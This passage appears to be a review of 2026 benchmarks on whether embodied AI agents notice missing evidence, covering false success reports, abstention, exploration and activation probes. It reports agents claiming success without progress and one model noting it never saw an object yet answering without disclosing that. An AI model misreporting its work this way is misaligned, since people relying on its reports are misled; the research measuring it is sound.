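A robot may also make an unsupported claim when it finishes a task. If it tells its owner that it has turned the stove off, the owner may leave the house without checking. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tests such reports with a benchmark called VIGIL. It has 1,000 tasks in simulated homes, such as finding an object, opening a container or checking whether a lamp is on. The agent sees only what is in front of it and receives no signal that an action has worked. To end a task, it must report a result, such as "success", "fail", "on" or "open", and the software compares this report with the simulation's true state.

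| Model | Reached the goal | Reached it and reported correctly | Made a false report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 56.4% | 24.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 46.7% | 37.8% | 18.4% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 40.4% | 37.1% | 37.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.2% | 24.7% | 54.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.2% | 21.1% | 69.9% |

InternVL3.5-38B had the opposite problem. It reached the goal about as often as Doubao-Seed-1.8, in 39.9% of tasks, but reported this correctly in only 17.4%. It often kept moving after it had finished, until it ran out of steps.

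Across the ten models that Chen and colleagues analysed most closely, 65% to 88% of false claims of success came when the agent had made no progress, even though the prompt warned against reporting success just because it looked plausible. The agents may have misjudged the situation or reported success only as a way to end the task. VIGIL cannot show which explanation is right, just as AbstainEQA cannot show whether a model missed a gap in its evidence or noticed the gap and answered anyway.

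Some errors occurred even when the evidence was in view. In one group of tasks, the agent only had to look at an object and report its state. When the object was visible at the end, Gemini 3.1 Pro reported the right state about 95% of the time, GPT-5.4 78% and Claude Sonnet 4 62%. Random guessing between two possible states would be right half the time. Requiring the robot to keep looking until the object is in view would not correct these errors.

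Chen and colleagues also tried telling the agents when an object was out of reach or their path was blocked. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate of correctly reported successes rose by 13 percentage points. The share of tasks in which Claude Sonnet 4 made false reports fell by 23 points, but its rate of correctly reported successes rose by less than one point, and more of its attempts ended without any report.

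On VIGIL's main score, an agent that fails a task and correctly reports "fail" gets 0, the same as one that fails and falsely reports "success". The separate false-report rate distinguishes the two, and it matters more to someone relying on the robot's report to decide whether to go home and check the stove.

### Rewarding a model for asking

If a robot can't see something, it may be able to ask a person to move whatever is in the way. *ProactiveBench* (De Min, Roy et al., 2026) tested 22 models on this. In one task, blocks hide an object, and the model can name the object, reply that it doesn't know, or ask the user to move the blocks. If it asks, it receives a clearer picture and chooses again. The models identified 98.3% of these objects in plain view, but only 8.2% when they first had to ask the user to move the blocks.

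Some models asked more often than others, but not necessarily because they understood what they were missing. When De Min and colleagues replaced the useful requests with irrelevant ones, such as asking to rewind the video when the picture was a sketch, several of the models that had asked most often still chose the irrelevant ones. Hints in the prompt made models ask more often, but in 16% of cases the model kept asking until it reached the limit.

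They then trained two small models by trial and error. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, a valid request earned a fixed reward r, and anything else earned 0. Each training example was a single exchange, so a model with probability p of answering correctly had an expected reward of p for answering and r for asking. The best policy was to ask whenever p was below r. With r = 0.5, the model should answer when p is above 0.5, and with r = 1, answering is never better than asking.

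| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Correct answers | Requests per task |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.0% | 0.4 |
| r = 0.5 | 37.4% | 0.9 |
| r = 0.75 | 38.6% | 1.2 |

With r = 1, the model asked 15.1 times per task and rarely gave a correct answer. Its accuracy on one set of videos fell to 5.4%, compared with 55.6% at r = 0.75. The other model, LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B, asked only 3.7 times per task with r = 1 and got 40.7% right, the highest accuracy in the experiment. Equal rewards can therefore lead to constant asking, but they don't always do so.

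Like KnowNo's cut-off, the reward does not depend on how serious a mistake would be. It is also no higher for "I don't know" than for a wrong answer. That makes sense when a person is available to move the blocks, but it gives the model no reason to abstain when nobody is available.

### When the robot should go and look

The robot in the first example could also drive to the bathroom. Suppose it gives the floor a 10% chance of being wet, and the penalties are 100 points for a false "dry", 5 for refusing to answer, and 2 for a trip to the bathroom. Answering "dry" then has an expected penalty of 10 points, so the trip has the lowest penalty and the robot should go and look. It should refuse to answer only if the trip had a penalty of more than 5 points, perhaps because the bathroom is upstairs and the robot cannot climb.

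AbstainEQA's main test gives the model a fixed set of images, so the model can't gather more information. That is fair for a question about a past event, but it makes abstaining the right response to some questions that a real robot could quickly answer by looking around.

RoboAbstention is less clear about whether a plan to look for a missing object counts as abstention. Its prompt tells the model that it can move around locally, so if somebody asks for a rubber duck that is not in the picture, a sensible robot would look around before giving up. Under the judge's instructions, a plan to scan the area first counts as abstention. But Yeke and colleagues list 287 of GPT-5.4's replies as failures because the model planned to search for the object and then pick it up. Similar plans could therefore pass or fail depending on how the model phrased them. Accepting all 287 replies would raise GPT-5.4's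 score only from 12.9% to 17.6%, so this ambiguity does not explain its poor result.

Searching is also wasteful if no view could provide the answer, as when a robot is asked who put the vase on the table. Wu and colleagues compared a robot's searches for answerable questions with its searches for versions that needed abstention. The robot reached the right place in 77% of searches with the answerable questions and 61% with the others. It processed an average of 36 images for the answerable questions and 51 for the others. Among the successful searches, those for missing information were longer in 10 of 13 cases.

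In *VLN-NF*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) send a simulated robot to a particular room for an object that is not there. The robot has to reach the room and search it before declaring that the object was not found. Its score depends on whether it reached the room, how much of the room it explored, and whether its decision was correct, so a robot that stops at the doorway and declares the object missing scores lower than one that has searched the room. The existing methods they tested often explored too little and stopped early.

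## Theory of Space: a test of whether models know which places they have not seen

Before a robot can report that an object is not in a room, it has to know which parts of the room it has searched. A mapping robot can look this up in its grid, but a vision-language model usually has no grid. Most benchmarks score only the model's final answer, so when it is wrong, they don't show whether the model missed the object, forgot where it was, or made a mistake in the geometry.

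*Theory of Space* (Zhang, Huang et al., 2026) tries to separate these causes by having models write out their maps as they explore. The name is based on theory of mind, the psychologists' term for working out what other people know and believe. The paper found that leading models of late 2025 were unreliable at identifying places they had not seen, especially when working from images. They also answered questions about a building less accurately when they had to choose which views to see.

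### Three rooms, twelve objects, twenty steps

Each scene in the main test has three connected rooms on a grid. Each room measures 6 × 6 units and contains four household objects, each facing north, south, east or west. The agent starts at a random position. It receives the number of rooms and the names of all 12 objects, information that a robot in a stranger's home would not have.

The agent can take these actions:

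- Go directly to an object or doorway in view.
- Turn by 90, 180 or 270 degrees.
- Observe what is in the 90 degrees ahead.
- Query the exact coordinates of an object in view. This costs twice as much as observing, and the models rarely used it.
- Stop exploring.

The agent explores for up to 20 steps, with no other task to complete, and decides when to stop. It then answers nine types of question, such as where the lamp is relative to the sofa or what it would see from a given spot. The test has 100 scenes and 2,700 questions.

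Every layout comes in a text version and an image version. Text observations look something like "chair, front-left, near". With images, the agent receives a rendered picture and has to judge directions and distances itself. A model that does well with text and badly with images probably has trouble with perception rather than spatial reasoning.

### Measuring what the agent could know

Zhang and colleagues score exploration in the text version by how far the observations narrow down the objects' positions:

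E = 1 − Σᵢ log₂ max(1, Cᵢ) / (N · log₂ M)

N is the number of objects, M is the number of positions each object could have at the start, and Cᵢ is the number of positions still possible for object i. Suppose there are two objects with 64 possible positions each, which is 6 bits of uncertainty per object, or 12 in total. The agent's observations narrow the first to 1 position and the second to 8, leaving 0 and 3 bits. The score is 1 − 3/12 = 0.75.

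In the benchmark, each object starts with 400 possible positions on a 20 × 20 map, or about 8.6 bits of uncertainty. One observation removes most of that uncertainty. For example, a chair described as "front-left" at a "mid" distance is between 22.5 and 45 degrees to the left and between 2 and 4 units away, which leaves three grid cells. A second view from elsewhere in the room can often show which cell is correct.

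A separate program calculates the score by ruling out positions that conflict with the observations. The score therefore measures the evidence an agent collected, and a model could score 1 and still draw the wrong map. The score also weights every object equally, as information gain does, which is reasonable because the agent doesn't know which objects the questions will be about.

### Picking out the unseen points

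The researchers question the model after each step to test what it has concluded. The model first writes a map listing the position and facing direction of every object it has observed. It then receives a floor plan without objects, marked with its own position and a set of candidate points, and picks the points it has not observed.

These are the F1 scores for the second task:

| Model | Text | Images |
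|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 64.5% | 53.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 79.2% | 70.2% |

How good these scores are depends on what share of the points were actually unobserved. A model that marked every point as unobserved would score 67% if half the points were unobserved and 50% if a third were. GPT-5.2's score with images is therefore weak evidence that it could distinguish seen places from unseen ones. Gemini 3 Pro's scores are stronger evidence. An occupancy grid would get every point right as long as the robot's position estimate was accurate.

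### Choosing views costs accuracy

Zhang and colleagues also gave the models observations collected by scripted explorers, so that the models only had to interpret them. These are the average scores on the nine types of question:

| Model | Text, supplied | Text, own exploration | Images, supplied | Images, own exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90.4% | 72.0% | 57.1% | 46.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 81.5% | 60.5% | 57.3% |
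| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.6% | 65.9% | 43.1% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-VL | 45.6% | 36.8% | 24.9% | 21.3% |

The text comparison is a little unfair to the models. The scripted explorer kept returning to the object with the most remaining possible positions until it had located every object, so it supplied more evidence than any model collected. A simpler script, called Scout, looks in four directions in each room before moving to the next. Like frontier exploration, it follows a fixed rule without estimating how useful a view would be. With Scout's text observations, GPT-5.2 scored 83.9% and Gemini 3 Pro 86.7%. When they chose their own views, GPT-5.2 scored about 12 points lower and Gemini about 5 points lower.

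Scout needed roughly 9 steps. With images, Gemini 3 Pro took 13.6, GPT-5.2 took 17.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took 19.6, close to the limit. Theory of Space summarises the models' step counts as 14 or more, but GPT-5.2 took only 11.4 with text.

In text, GPT-5.2 often stopped exploring too early. It learned a lot in its first few steps because it went straight to each new door, but it tended to leave rooms partly unexplored. Its gains then levelled off, and it finished with less information than Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini usually looked all around a room before moving on, much as Scout does. Claude followed no clear pattern. It collected more information than GPT-5.2 but answered fewer questions correctly, so thorough exploration was not enough by itself.

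Agents in the benchmark are meant to achieve good coverage in few steps, but the benchmark does not define how much added coverage justifies another step. An agent therefore cannot calculate when another look stops being worthwhile, and stopping early is not strictly an error. Even so, GPT-5.2 stopped exploring with steps left and then answered questions on incomplete evidence.

Models scored lower when they chose their own views than when they were given observations, and this gap usually grew in larger buildings. For GPT-5.2 with images, it was 7.8 points with two rooms, 11.1 with three and 12.3 with four. Gemini's gap with images also grew, from 0.5 to 4.7 points. In text, however, Gemini's gap shrank from 6.1 points to 3.5, an exception to what Zhang and colleagues describe as a general pattern.

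Three people also took the test, on five text scenes and five image scenes. They averaged 96.4% in 9.8 steps with images and 86.7% in 10.8 steps with text. When they could use instruments such as protractors and compasses, they reached 99.0% in both versions. They outscored Gemini by 5 points with text, but three people are too few to show that humans do better on that version. Their 39-point lead with images is too large to attribute to the small sample.

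### Maps that get worse as the agent explores

The written maps suggest that some errors arise after a model first sees an object. With images, GPT-5.2 scored 72.4% on the positions of objects it had just seen for the first time, but its final map scored 42.0% on position. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell less, from 68.5% to 62.5%.

Some of that drop comes from objects the model never found. The final map's score is multiplied by the share of objects on it, so a model that places 9 of the 12 objects perfectly and never finds the others gets 75%. GPT-5.2 often leaves rooms half explored, which would lower its score even if it forgot nothing.

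The models also made some existing map entries less accurate. After each step, the researchers checked whether the recorded position of each previously seen object was at least as accurate as before. When the models worked from images, positions passed this check 56.4% of the time for GPT-5.2 and 62.0% for Gemini. Some of the failures may be harmless, because the models rewrite the whole map at each step and the check counts any worsening, however slight. A robot's occupancy grid avoids this problem because the standard update changes only cells that the sensor has just measured.

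Facing directions were the weakest part. In the final maps from images, GPT-5.2 got 20.2% of them right and Gemini got 32.2%. Choosing among the four directions at random would get 25% right. In text, both models got above 90%.

### What a written map proves

A model that writes a bad map might still answer questions from a better internal representation, or it might have no map until asked for one. Zhang and colleagues ran three checks for these possibilities.

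Theory of Space first gave the models the true map and asked the usual questions. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored about 95%, in text and in images. So the map format holds enough information to answer the questions, and the models can use a correct map when they have one. This does not show that they used a map of their own when they explored.

In the second check, requiring the models to write out their map before answering slightly lowered their scores. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a model's internal belief contains information that is lost when it writes the map. Alternatively, the model may work out each answer directly from the record of observations, and a flawed map may interfere with this. Either way, the written map does not fully capture what the model relies on.

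The third check measured how closely the accuracy of the maps correlated with the accuracy of the answers. With images, the correlation was 0.57 for GPT-5.2 and 0.65 for Gemini. With text, it was 0.42 and 0.47. Map accuracy thus accounts statistically for between 17% and 42% of the variation in scores. Poor exploration would make both the map and the answers less accurate, so the two could be correlated even if the model never used a map to answer. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation does not establish a cause.

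A more direct test would be to change one object's position in the model's own map and see whether its answers changed to match. Researchers can also look for beliefs in a model's hidden activations, the numbers it computes internally, as the next section discusses. A written map is still useful for diagnosis. If it puts the lamp in the wrong room, an engineer can start by investigating that error. The same caution applies to the unseen points, since a model might fail to identify them when asked yet explore sensibly, or identify them correctly and explore poorly.

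### When objects move after the agent has seen them

If an object has moved since the agent last looked, its current position is also unseen state. This is harder for the agent to notice because it already has a recorded position for the object. Zhang and colleagues adapted the false-belief test from developmental psychology. After the agent finishes exploring, the software moves or turns four objects. The agent keeps its record of the first visit and goes back to find out what has changed.

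| | GPT-5.2, text | Gemini 3 Pro, text | GPT-5.2, images | Gemini 3 Pro, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identified moved objects (F1) | 98.4% | 98.8% | 68.0% | 82.5% |
| Identified turned objects (F1) | 97.9% | 98.7% | 14.3% | 23.9% |
| Steps after seeing the last change | 0.6 | 0.2 | 6.2 | 3.2 |
| Inertia, position | 12.5% | 5.7% | 34.7% | 14.4% |
| Inertia, facing direction | 5.5% | 7.9% | 68.9% | 51.1% |

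The last two rows measure belief inertia, which is keeping an old belief after observing evidence against it. For position, the score is

inertia = cos θ · exp(−d² / 2σ²)

Here θ is the angle, measured at the object's true new position, between the directions to the model's current and previous estimates of its location. The distance between those estimates is d, and σ is the model's typical error on objects that stayed put. Suppose the model had placed a chair at (1, 1), the software moves the chair to (5, 1), and σ is 1 unit. The score is 1 if the model keeps its estimate at (1, 1), 0.61 if it moves the estimate to (2, 1), and 0.01 if it moves it to (4, 1). If the errors were in random directions, the scores would average about 0.

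For facing direction, the score is how often the model repeats its old estimate for an object that has turned. GPT-5.2's 68.9% is hard to interpret because the model could barely judge facing directions from images in the first place, and a model that wrote "north" for everything would score 100% without holding on to any belief. The position scores are better evidence of inertia, because the models could judge positions fairly well. These scores are also higher with images than with text, by a factor of nearly three.

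The test may be easier than real life in one respect, because the agent goes back to look for changes, whereas a household robot fetching a cup usually has no warning that someone has moved it.

### Making the agent compare what it expected with what it saw

*Seeing Isn't Believing*, the April 2026 study of household agents that found belief inertia in ALFWorld, also proposes a remedy. Wang and colleagues call it Estimate-Verify-Update. Instead of relying on the full history, the agent keeps a short written description of the situation and revises it after every action:

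1. It writes what it expected the action to do.
2. It compares this with the observation and notes any conflict.
3. It rewrites its description to match.

In one example, an agent sees a knife on a table but keeps searching for a knife. This procedure would require it to write that a knife is on the table before choosing its next action.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on ALFWorld and two other text simulations, one of household tasks and one of science experiments. Changing only the prompt of DeepSeek V3.2 raised success rates by an average of 3.3 percentage points. Training small Qwen models to follow the procedure raised their success rates by an average of 10.4 points. For example, one model with 3 billion parameters went from 70.8% to 79.1% on unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks. The gains were larger on harder tasks.

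They also checked whether the agent did better merely because it wrote more before acting. A version of DeepSeek that reflected on its actions several times wrote slightly more than the new method (153 tokens against 138) but succeeded in fewer tasks (46.3% against 49.8%). In the original cases where agents had ignored an observation, the new procedure changed the measured belief from incorrect to correct, mostly at the third step.

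It is unclear how much the prediction contributes. Wang and colleagues argue that the agent notices a surprise because it commits to an expectation beforehand. But in their formulas, the model writes its expectation with the new observation already in its input, so it can adjust the expectation to fit.

The remedy has not been shown to work with images. All three simulations describe the surroundings in text, and inertia in *Theory of Space* was mild in text and much stronger with images. Wang and colleagues warn that their method may become unstable when observations are noisy or ambiguous. If a model misreads a picture, comparing its expectation with the misreading could confirm the old belief. The two papers also measure inertia differently, one by the model's preference between "yes" and "no" and the other by coordinates on a map, so their numbers are not comparable.

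### How models from later in 2026 do

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro are about a year old, and newer models are far more capable in simulated spaces. In *SpaceAct* (2026), a set of 44 spatial puzzles that includes mazes, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 93.2%, GPT-6 Astra 84.1% and Gemini 4 Argon 65.9%. In *Mine Odyssey* (2026), a set of 180 tasks in Minecraft copies of real places, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 85.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 73.9%. Both benchmarks score whether the model completes the task, so a model that wanders until it succeeds can do well without keeping track of what it has not seen.

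*Planning with the Views* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by several of the *Theory of Space* researchers, tested whether models could work out where in a scanned room a photograph had been taken. The models had a plan of the room and could move a virtual camera for up to ten turns. The best of the 13 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded in 21.3% of cases. Across the models, more than 90% of the successes came only after the view in the photograph had become visible. The models generally moved until they happened to see that view, and rarely inferred where it was.

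*Seeking in Space* (Liu, Li and colleagues, November 2026) is the test of late-2026 models most similar to *Theory of Space*. It uses photographs from 72 scanned indoor scenes. A model starts from one view, makes up to 40 moves, and then answers several questions about distances and directions. For 63 of the 962 questions in the main results, the researchers removed every view of the object the question asked about, so the right response is that the answer can't be determined.

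| Model | Good route supplied | Random walk supplied | Own exploration | Declined unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 85.6% | 70.1% | 74.0% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 89.7% | 61.8% | 68.7% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 80.9% | 59.2% | 61.2% | 15.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 86.9% | 61.4% | 55.1% | 84.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 75.3% | 55.6% | 45.2% | 50.3% |

The gap between supplied and self-gathered views therefore remains, at 12 to 32 points for these models. The Claude models stopped early, after a median of 11 to 17 steps. The GPT models mostly continued until they ran out of moves, though about a third of Sol's and Terra's moves returned them to views they had already seen.

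Poor choices of view explain only part of the gap, because the stronger models chose useful views but then lost the older pictures. An exploring model kept only its starting picture and the eight most recent, while a model given a route saw all the pictures at once. When Liu and colleagues limited the random walk to the same number of pictures, Sol's lead over it grew from 7 points to 26 and Opus's from 4 to 12.

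Supplied views also have to be well chosen. When Hong and colleagues gave 30 views from a random path to GPT-5, it judged whether objects were touching with 41.7% accuracy, compared with 64.2% when it chose its own views.

Liu and colleagues also asked two of the models where each object was, with the option of replying that they did not know:

| Object | GPT-6.1 Terra gave a position | Typical error | Claude Haiku 5.5 gave a position | Typical error |
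|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen, picture still available | 91.4% | 0.4 m | 90.8% | 0.5 m |
| Seen, picture no longer available | 14.6% | 1.4 m | 47.2% | 2.1 m |
| Never seen | 18.3% | 1.9 m | 29.7% | 2.4 m |

Both models usually reported an unseen object's position as unknown, and the positions they did give tended to be far off. Terra treated objects it had seen and lost much like objects it had never seen. It still had a text record of its moves, but it had apparently not recorded where the objects were along the way.

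Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score for its own exploration and declined none of the unanswerable questions. In 37.4% of its episodes, it noted that it had never seen one of the objects and then answered anyway, without showing this in its answers. In one case it wrote "table never seen, so Q2 and Q3 are guesses". The scoring encourages guessing, because declining an answerable question earns no points and a guess may be right.

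## Whether models detect missing evidence but answer anyway

Most wrong answers don't include a note like the one Claude Opus 5.5 wrote about the table, so it is unclear whether the model missed the gap in its evidence or detected it and answered anyway. Researchers have begun to examine models' internal activations to find out.

Suppose someone asks a household agent whether the scissors are in a drawer that it has never opened. Three separate claims might be true of the agent:

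- It represents the gap, meaning that its activations differ reliably between drawers it has looked into and drawers it has not.
- It reports the gap, meaning that it admits it has not looked when the prompt invites it to.
- It uses the gap, meaning that it opens the drawer or declines to answer without any such invitation.

A model may represent that evidence is missing, report it, or take it into account when answering. Only the last helps a person looking for scissors, but the first two affect which remedies could work. In tests with physics videos, several models were much better at representing and reporting missing evidence than at taking it into account. In a test of judging sizes from a misleading angle, researchers could barely find the relevant information in the model.

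### One change that makes the outcome unknowable

Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026), in *TRAPSBench*, built 1,404 pairs of test cases with a physics simulator. One case in each pair has a definite answer, and a single change makes the other unanswerable:

- In 202 pairs, an opaque wall hides the outcome.
- In 500 pairs, the video stops too early. Dice tumble down steps, for example, and the last frames are missing. Tiny differences in motion decide the result, so nobody could predict it from the rest.
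- In 702 pairs, the video stays the same and the question changes to one it cannot answer, such as "What is the weight of the red color?"

The standard prompt told each model that it was part of a robot's control system and should give a final answer. It did not mention declining. A guided prompt also instructed the model to reply "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient.

The benchmark's main score is

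score = A × max(0, R − F)

A is the share of answerable questions that the model gets right. R is the share of unanswerable questions on which it abstains, and F is the share of answerable questions on which it abstains. A model with A = 0.70, R = 0.40 and F = 0.05 scores 0.70 × (0.40 − 0.05) = 0.245. Each answer to an unanswerable question lowers R, so a model that never abstains scores 0 even if it gets every answerable question right. A model that always abstains also scores 0. The researchers call this a calibration score, but it ignores stated confidence, so "probably blue" and "blue" both count as answers.

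These are the results for six of the 16 models:

| Model | R, standard prompt | R, guided prompt | F, guided prompt | Score, standard | Score, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49% | 78% | 4.3% | 0.292 | 0.467 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30% | 83% | 4.2% | 0.199 | 0.564 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 18% | 64% | 1.7% | 0.126 | 0.447 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 3% | 34% | 0.9% | 0.018 | 0.224 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 43% | 76% | 25.6% | 0.160 | 0.215 |
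| Qwen3-VL 8B | 28% | 39% | 8.9% | 0.142 | 0.155 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest of the 16 models under the standard prompt. All 16 are older than GPT-6 and Gemini 4, so the scores may not apply to current models.

Adding one sentence to the prompt raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's abstention rate on unanswerable questions from 30% to 83%, while its needless abstentions rose only from 1.5% to 4.2%. The larger models tested became much better at separating answerable from unanswerable questions, which is good evidence that they could report missing information they had otherwise ignored. The smaller models improved less, and Gemma refused a quarter of the questions it should have answered. In AbstainEQA, a similar prompt made a small Qwen model refuse most of the answerable questions too.

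Models noticed that a question was impossible about four times as often as they noticed a gap in the video. They also did better when they could see that something blocked the view. In an earlier version of the benchmark, they abstained 41% of the time when asked which of two balls racing through a tunnel came out first, but never when asked whether a block would slide off a surface. A home robot will often face missing information with no visible sign that it is missing, since a picture of a tidy kitchen doesn't show which cupboards the robot hasn't opened.

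### Reading the signal from inside the model

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from the activations in one of a model's layers. Pramono and colleagues trained probes on Qwen3-VL 8B to distinguish answerable from unanswerable cases.

Testing a probe on the same kind of pair it was trained on is too easy. A video with a wall in it looks different from one without, and such a probe separated the two perfectly from the first layer. The researchers therefore trained each probe on one kind of pair and tested it on another, for example training on walls and testing on unfinished videos. A probe can pass this test only if the model represents the two kinds of gap similarly.

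The researchers measured success by AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random unanswerable case above a random answerable one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. The paper's headline figure of 0.91 is the best of 12 combinations for this model, and the worst was 0.57. The researchers also reported the result from whichever layer did best on each test, which makes the probes look somewhat better than they are.

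An AUROC of 0.91 is not directly comparable with an abstention rate of 28%. But a model's own choices to answer or abstain can go on the same scale, where they come to (1 + R − F)/2. This calculation uses the published rates for Qwen3-VL 8B with the standard prompt:

| Test videos | Model's own choices | Probes trained on other kinds of pair |
|---|---|---|
| A wall hides the outcome | 0.54 | 0.84 to 0.88 |
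| The video stops too early | 0.50 | 0.65 to 0.81 |

On the unfinished videos, the model's behaviour hardly distinguished answerable from unanswerable cases, while even the weakest probe did better than chance. The probes were not just detecting an intention to abstain, because when the researchers kept only the unanswerable cases that the model had answered anyway, the average AUROC for each type of transfer fell by less than 0.03. Probes also worked on two models from other families, Gemma 4 E4B and LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B.

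To test whether the signal affects behaviour, Pramono and colleagues took the average difference in activations between unanswerable and answerable cases and added it to the model's activations as it ran. With the guided prompt, this raised Qwen's abstention on answerable questions from 11% to 54%, and subtracting the difference lowered abstention on unanswerable questions from 67% to 32%. With the standard prompt, adding it raised abstention only from 0% to 1%, as if the prompt had blocked the signal from affecting the answer. This blockage was only partial in Gemma and absent in LLaVA, so it isn't a general property of such models.

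The researchers acknowledge that the added difference might encode a general tendency to hedge, and that the experiment does not establish how the model normally comes to abstain. The experiment does show that something close to the decoded signal can change what the model does.

The evidence is still too weak to say that the model knows the answer is missing and hides this. The researchers examined about 100 failures from each of six models, and in 87% to 99% of them the model described something that was not in the video. For instance, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the exact times at which an object entered, hit a wall and bounced back, although the whole motion was out of sight. In 17% to 24% of failures by the three models with readable reasoning, the reasoning included doubts that the final answer left out. In the other failures, any signal in the activations did not appear in the text.

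### Why a signal that can be decoded may do nothing

A model's activations contain much information that later layers never use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on model internals, adds that a probe may pick up something that is only correlated with the property of interest, and that a powerful enough probe can score well by exploiting noise.

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) demonstrates the problem in small models that process strings of brackets. Probes could decode the current nesting depth, a distance, and which bracket was open most recently. Removing the first two from the activations hardly affected performance, but performance collapsed when the model's access to the third was blocked, so the model relied only on the third.

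Larger models show the same pattern. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke a probe for true and false statements in Gemma 2 9B into its component features. Removing features that both the probe and the model used changed up to 27% of the model's outputs. Removing an equal number that only the probe used changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%.

Probes can also miss information that affects a model's answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, probes recovered little about the count, yet swapping in activations from another image changed the model's answer. A failed probe is therefore only weak evidence that a signal is absent.

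### An agent that moves the wrong way

The TRAPSBench models only watched videos, while *Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that had to choose moves. In one task, a language model crosses a 5 × 5 grid with hidden obstacles, observing the four neighbouring cells at each step. The prompt lists every cell observed so far as free or blocked and describes the rest as unknown. Qwen2.5-7B reached the goal in 12.6% of 1,400 grids, GPT-OSS-20B in 54.6% and Qwen2.5-32B in 58.1%. The agents often went back and forth between the same cells.

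The researchers trained a linear probe on activations from just before the model chose its move. They trained it to predict how many steps would remain after each possible move if every unknown cell were free, which many route planners call the free-space assumption. For example, if the goal is three cells above the agent and the agent has just found an obstacle directly above it, a move left or right leaves four steps and a move down leaves six.

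In 58% of the situations, Qwen2.5-7B chose a worse move although the probe had ranked the best one first. The figure was 38% for GPT-OSS-20B and 34% for Qwen2.5-32B. The opposite error, in which the model chose a good move but the probe was wrong, occurred in under 2%. Similar gaps appear in text tasks. A probe in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) recovered the right answer in 74% of one set of trials that the model had answered wrongly, and *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) reports a gap for yes-or-no questions about cause and effect.

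The probe may have learned to estimate distances that the model had never compared, since it was trained on 1,200 grids and the activations contained the agent's whole partial map. The researchers' next experiment supports this possibility. When they pushed the activations in the direction that the probe read, the agent's choices changed little and inconsistently.

A second method, which learned how activations change when the same cell switches from free to blocked, worked better. When the probe selected the move and this method altered the activations, success on 100 new grids rose from 14% to 30% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 58% to 64% for GPT-OSS-20B and from 59% to 68% for Qwen2.5-32B. The activations contained the useful information, but altering them along the direction a probe used to read it worked poorly for changing behaviour.

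These results concern the value of a move, not whether the model detects that evidence is missing. Luo and colleagues trained another probe to label all 25 cells as free, blocked or unknown, and it got the entire map right in 72% to 80% of cases. But the prompt had already supplied that map, so the result shows that the model retained what it had read. It doesn't establish whether a model working from a camera would register which cells it had not seen.

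### A misleading view

*Seeing Isn't Knowing* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on simulated rooms photographed from different positions. In some pictures, furniture hid at least 95% of the object in question. In others, two objects were fully visible, but the camera was so close to the smaller one that it looked larger. The models could always answer "Cannot determine".

| Model | Declined when the object was hidden | Misleading view: chose the object that looked larger | Misleading view: declined | Picked the useful view when asked |
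|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 21.1% | 61.1% | 16.7% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 8.4% | 63.5% | 8.9% | 53.7% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 51.4% | 68.4% | 6.2% | 50.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 42.0% | 65.6% | 27.1% | 24.6% |

The models answered well when asked directly whether an object was visible, but when asked about a hidden object's size or position, they often failed to take into account that it was hidden. GPT-5.4 had a similar problem with misleading views. It picked the most useful of five views 71% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing, but it seldom declined to judge from a misleading one.

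In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, probes easily decoded which object looked larger in the picture, but decoded which one was physically larger at close to chance. The model may have had no usable signal about the right answer. The researchers also tested 35 pairs of real objects, each photographed from two positions. GPT-5-mini gave contradictory answers for 30 of the pairs, each time choosing whichever object looked larger.

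A model can learn to recognise a bad view even when it can't work out the answer. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on examples of both problems, then tested it on new scenes. After training, it trusted appearances in 0% of misleading views, down from 59%, and declined to answer in 86%, up from 38%. It named the physically larger object in only 14%. Its accuracy on clear views rose from 16% to 79%, so it had not simply learned to decline every question about size.

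### Choosing a remedy

If a model can already report missing evidence, the simplest remedy is to instruct it to do so. Wang and Nalisnick (2026), in *Are Vision Language Models Robust to Classic Uncertainty Challenges?*, found that prompting models to abstain made them much more reliable on ordinary photographs. Prompting did not work for classifying galaxies, because the models lacked the specialist knowledge to judge their own uncertainty.

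A designer with access to the model's activations could also run a probe on them and act on its warnings. Suppose the probe flags 70% of unanswerable questions and wrongly flags 25% of the others, which is plausible for an AUROC of about 0.8. If 324 of 1,000 questions need abstention, the rate in the AbstainEQA survey, the probe would catch 227 of them and raise 169 false alarms. Refusing to answer after every alarm would produce many needless refusals, but if the robot took another look instead, most false alarms would delay it by a few seconds.

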